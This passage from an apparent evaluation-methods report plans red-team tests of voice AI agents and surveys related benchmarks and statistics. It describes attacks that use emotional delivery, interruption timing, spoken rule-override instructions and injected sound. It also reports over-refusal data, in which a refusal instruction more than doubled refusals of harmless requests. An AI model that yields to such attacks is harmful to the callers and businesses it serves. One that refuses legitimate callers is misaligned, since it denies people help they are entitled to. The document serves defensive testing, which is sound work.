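An attack success rate doesn't distinguish refusals from truncated answers. Suppose an interruption lowers compliance from 40 calls in 100 to 15, which makes the attack success rate 15%. If refusals rise from 55 to 80, the agent has probably become safer. If truncated answers rise from 5 to 30 instead, the caller may only need to ask again.

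In interrupted calls, the team should label the words before and after the interruption separately so it can count real reversals. The tool log gets its own label because an agent can refuse aloud while a request it sent earlier is still running.

Calls that fit none of the labels, for example because the line failed or the judge returned no result, should still appear in the results. Meyer and colleagues counted these calls as failures, which can make the result for a single scenario misleading. Their agents correctly handled a spoken instruction to override the rules in 32 of 33 calls. The remaining call had no grade, so there is no evidence that any agent followed the instruction.

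### Harmless callers and ordinary interruptions

An agent that refuses everyone would pass every test described so far, so each set of attacks needs a matching set of harmless calls. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for text agents by pairing every attack with at least one legitimate task. Many of its attacks also contain a legitimate request that the agent should still complete.

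Feng and colleagues' results show that a test using only attacks can miss a rise in refusals of harmless requests. When they gave ten models a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 28.0% to 7.7%, but the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%. A separate program that screened the audio raised that refusal rate less, to 30.7%, but also lowered the attacks' success rate less, to 19.0%.

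Refusals can also distort speed measurements. The screening program cut the average time for requests that all the models rejected from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds, largely because it blocked nearly half of them before the model ran. It slightly slowed requests that every model answered, from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds. The team should therefore report the delay for answered calls separately.

For tone, the harmless set should use the same five deliveries. A frightened customer reporting a stolen card should get the same help as a calm customer who uses the same words. The set should also include callers with speech impairments.

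For timing, the harmless set needs real corrections, backchannels and remarks to someone else in the room, played at the same moments as the attack. These examples must call for different responses from the agent. Negi and colleagues describe a benchmark called ECHO, in which the same overlapping words follow different conversations, so the agent should stop in one case and continue in the other. The agent earns credit only if it gets both cases right, so one that always stops or never stops scores zero.

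### Judging a pause by what the speaker meant

To test ordinary conversation, the team also needs a standard for good timing. Many benchmarks count a reply as correct if it starts within a fixed time after the user stops speaking. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* that the right moment depends on the speaker's intention. For example, a customer wants a quick answer when she asks for her balance, but wants the agent to wait when she hesitates after saying "pounds".

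Their benchmark, TACT, is unrelated to *TACT-Bench*. It contains 9,728 short episodes, most from public recordings of conversations. At least three people labelled the speaker's intention in each episode as one of six types. The table shows the researchers' estimates of what a human listener would do. The times are means for the first and last two rows and medians for the others.

| What the speaker is doing | Chance that the listener stays silent | Typical timing of a response |
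|---|---:|---:|
| Asking for an immediate answer | 5% | 0.4 s after the turn |
| Asking something that needs thought | 40% | 1.9 s after |
| Asking a rhetorical question | 85% | 2.6 s after |
| Pausing but keeping the turn | 90% | 3.0 s after |
| Inviting a backchannel or similar help | 45% | 0.1 s before the turn ends |
| Abandoning the turn | 50% | 2.8 s after |

The silence figures come from people's ratings of whether silence would be acceptable. They may be somewhat high, since the figure for rhetorical questions is 85%, but people in the test recordings stayed silent after 74% of them.

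The benchmark then compares the agent's response with the whole range of human timings:

penalty = ∫ w(t) × [F(t) − R(t)]² dt

F(t) is the share of people who would have responded by time t. R(t) is 0 until the agent responds and 1 afterwards. The weight w(t) is larger at the moments that matter most for that intention. If the agent answers at 0.3 seconds when almost nobody would respond before two seconds, F is near 0 and R is 1 between those times, so the penalty grows. Where the labels disagree, the benchmark mixes the human timings for the possible intentions.

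The best of eleven systems, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, scored 0.47 out of 1, while people scored 0.86. Most systems answered too quickly whatever the speaker meant. People responded to 7% of rhetorical questions within a second, while Moshi responded to at least 95% in that time. Moshi ranked second under a fixed-window method because it was fast, but tenth under the new method. The new method's scores also correlated better with people's judgments of the conversations (0.81 compared with 0.46).

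When the formula scores one response at a time, it favors an agent that always responds at the human median over one whose timing varies exactly as people's does. At a moment by which 30% of people would have responded, the varying agent has an average squared error of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). The median agent has not yet spoken, so its error is only 0.09 (0.3²). Its error is also lower at every other moment except the median itself. A high score therefore shows suitable timing but not humanlike variety.

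A single overall score can also hide a useless agent. A system that never responded scored 0.42 on pauses, higher than all seven open models, but only 0.06 on ordinary turn changes.

A team can use the idea without the full method. Several people can listen to the pauses in the harmless calls, label the speaker's intention and mark when a reply would be welcome. The team can then compare the agent's timing with those marks. The calls should match the agent's own language and callers, because Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted their timings to English conversations.

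### How many calls to make

Suppose the team has 95 requests, the number that Qian and Li kept after their checks. It tests five deliveries at four timings and repeats each combination three times:

95 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 5,700 calls

5,700 × 15 seconds = 85,500 seconds ≈ 24 hours

This is one day on a single line. At $0.05 a minute, OpenAI's listed price for GPT-Live-1, the voice model would cost about $71. The harmless set would roughly double the time and the cost. Fifteen seconds is enough for one request and an answer but not for a whole service call. At three minutes each, the same number of calls would take 285 hours. The team could run several calls at once, but should keep the number of simultaneous calls constant because a busy system may answer more slowly.

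Adding another delay would take 1,425 more calls (about six hours) in all five deliveries, but only 285 (just over an hour) in the neutral voice alone. It therefore makes sense to run the detailed delay sweep in the neutral voice and test the other deliveries at the four main timings.

Simulated callers make longer tests easier, but they also make mistakes. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and found that the agent caused only 79% to 90% of the failures. Their simulator can place interruptions in 200-millisecond steps and does not have to run in real time. This makes timing easy to repeat, but measuring network delay still requires real-time calls.

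### Why 60 recordings are not 60 independent tests

In Qian and Li's human recordings, speakers coached to sound panicked succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts (41.7%), but the 60 recordings were three readings of the same 20 requests. An agent that readily answers a request will probably answer it whoever reads it, so the second and third recordings of a request add less information than a new request would.

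A standard formula adjusts for this:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of recordings, m is the number per request and ρ is the correlation between results for the same request. With three recordings per request and a correlation of 0.5, the result is:

60 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 30

The table shows how the correlation changes the uncertainty around 41.7%, using an approximate 95% interval.

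| Correlation | Effective number of recordings | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60 | 29–54% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 24–59% |
| 1 | 20 | 20–63% |

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the same three people read every request. If one of them acts panic badly, that affects 20 recordings. Qian and Li warn against treating the recordings as 60 independent samples.

The same problem limits the value of repeated calls, so adding new requests helps more than adding runs. For one delivery at one timing, the larger test makes 285 calls (95 requests with three runs each). If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, these count as about 143 independent calls. More runs of the same 95 requests could never raise that number above 190 (95 / 0.5), but using 190 requests with three runs each would raise it to 285.

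Repetition is still useful for checking whether an agent is consistent. *DuplexWorld* (2026) describes Passᵏ, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a scenario. If an agent refuses a request 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it refuses all three times in only 73% of cases (0.9³), so a caller who tries three times has a 27% chance of getting through at least once.

### Comparing the same requests in pairs

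Using the same requests in every condition lets each request act as its own control. McNemar's test, which Qian and Li used to compare their attack with StyleBreak, counts only the requests on which two conditions gave different results.

Suppose an angry voice succeeds on 20 of 95 requests and a panicked voice on 30. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the two groups overlap:

| Requests on which both succeed | Only anger succeeds | Only panic succeeds | p-value |
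|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 2 | 12 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither voice were better. The totals are identical in both rows, but only the first row gives good evidence of a difference. Readers can't make this check if a report publishes only the totals.

McNemar's test needs one result per request. If the team runs each request three times, it can use the majority result. Alternatively, it can average the runs and estimate the uncertainty by randomly resampling whole requests. It should not count the three runs as separate requests.

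The team also has to decide in advance which comparison matters most. Five deliveries and four timings make 20 combinations, or 19 comparisons with the neutral, uninterrupted baseline. If none has a real effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. If the team picks the best interruption from a first round, it should test it again on new requests.

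The results should give the success rate both per recording and per request. With Qian and Li's six deliveries, the rates were 29.1% per recording and 46.3% per request. The per-request rate describes an attacker who gets six attempts.

A fair comparison between that attacker and an ordinary caller requires giving the neutral voice as many attempts as the attacker. In the larger test, five deliveries with three runs each give 15 attempts per request at each timing, but the neutral voice has only three. Twelve more neutral runs per request would make the number of attempts equal for uninterrupted calls. This would add 1,140 calls, or nearly five hours.

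### Checking the judge against people

Nobody can listen to thousands of answers quickly, so a language model will usually assign the labels. Even a small error rate in that model can hide much of an effect. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

measured rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

A true rate of 4% would appear as 8.4%, and a true rate of 40% would appear as 39%. The attack would have made harmful answers ten times as common, but the measured increase would be less than fivefold.

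To estimate such errors, people should label a sample of the answers without knowing the judge's verdict. Simple agreement is a poor measure when harmful answers are rare. If 10 of 200 answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

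For that useless judge, both kinds of agreement are 95% and kappa is 0. Qian and Li's three judges reached 0.76.

The sample should include answers from every combination of delivery and timing, because a judge may be less accurate on fragments than on complete answers. Two hundred answers across 20 combinations is only ten each, enough to notice a serious problem but not to measure an error rate, so the team could label more answers for its main comparison. It should also check each label separately. Negi and colleagues report that a judge's reliability depends on what it measures, so good agreement on refusals does not guarantee good agreement on truncation.

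People who judge the agent's answers should read the caller's request and listen only to the agent's channel, because hearing a panicked caller might influence their judgment. A guardrail that is part of the agent should not also judge its answers, as Llama Guard 3 partly did in the tests of Pro-Guard.

### What existing benchmarks and guidance cover

Companies also publish advice on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming Voice AI* (Stewart, 2025) recommends automated tests with varied accents, phrasing and tone, repeated continuously because an agent's behaviour may change after retraining or a new integration. Repeating the tests is sound advice, and using a smaller, fixed set of calls would make it affordable. But the article, from a security vendor, gives no guidance on interruption timing, controls or the number of calls.

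The table compares the protocol with this advice and ten research projects. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests agents with users who change or withdraw requests while a tool is running, or who interrupt while the agent reads out a result.

| Source | Same words in different tones | Interruption or reply timing | Deliberate attack | Actions or records checked | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
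| Qian and Li | Yes | No | Yes | No | Emotional speech |
| Feng and colleagues | Partly, mixed with other changes | No | Yes | No | Ordinary requests |
| Roh and colleagues | No | Several fixed delays, with controls | Yes | No | No |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | No | Agent's timing compared with people's | No | No | Ordinary conversation |
| Ray and colleagues | No | Adjustable | No | Final records | Customer service |
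| *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* | No | Pauses and self-corrections | No | Calls to simulated tools | Recorded human requests |
| *IHBench* | No | Interruptions of the agent | No | Whether the task resumes correctly | Ordinary interruptions |
| *Joi-Bench-Task* | No | During tool use and spoken results | No | Tool calls | Changed and withdrawn requests |
| Meyer and colleagues | No | No | Yes, mainly through wording | Tool calls and final records | Ordinary calls |
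| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | No, text only | No | Yes | Actions | Paired with each attack |
| Stewart | Varied tone, without fixed words | No | Yes | No | No |

Several important combinations are missing from every row:

- **Tone and interruption timing:** nobody varies both while keeping the words fixed, so it is unknown whether a panicked caller gains more from interrupting than a calm one.
- **Attacks through timing on an agent with tools:** Roh and colleagues test the attack without tools, and *Joi-Bench-Task* tests interruptions during tool use without an attacker.
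- **Emotional but honest callers with real tasks:** no test checks whether a frightened customer's card ends up frozen as reliably as a calm customer's when both say the same thing.
- **Sound injected during the response delay:** no test plays it to a live agent and then checks the account records.

Tests of what agents do also rarely use human speech. Negi and colleagues found 21 benchmarks that measure the outcome of a task, and only five of them use recordings of real people. Of those five, only *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* runs the tool calls, and it runs them on simulated services. The 5,700-call design would cover the first two gaps if each request required a tool and the team compared the account records after every call. The harmless set would cover the third.
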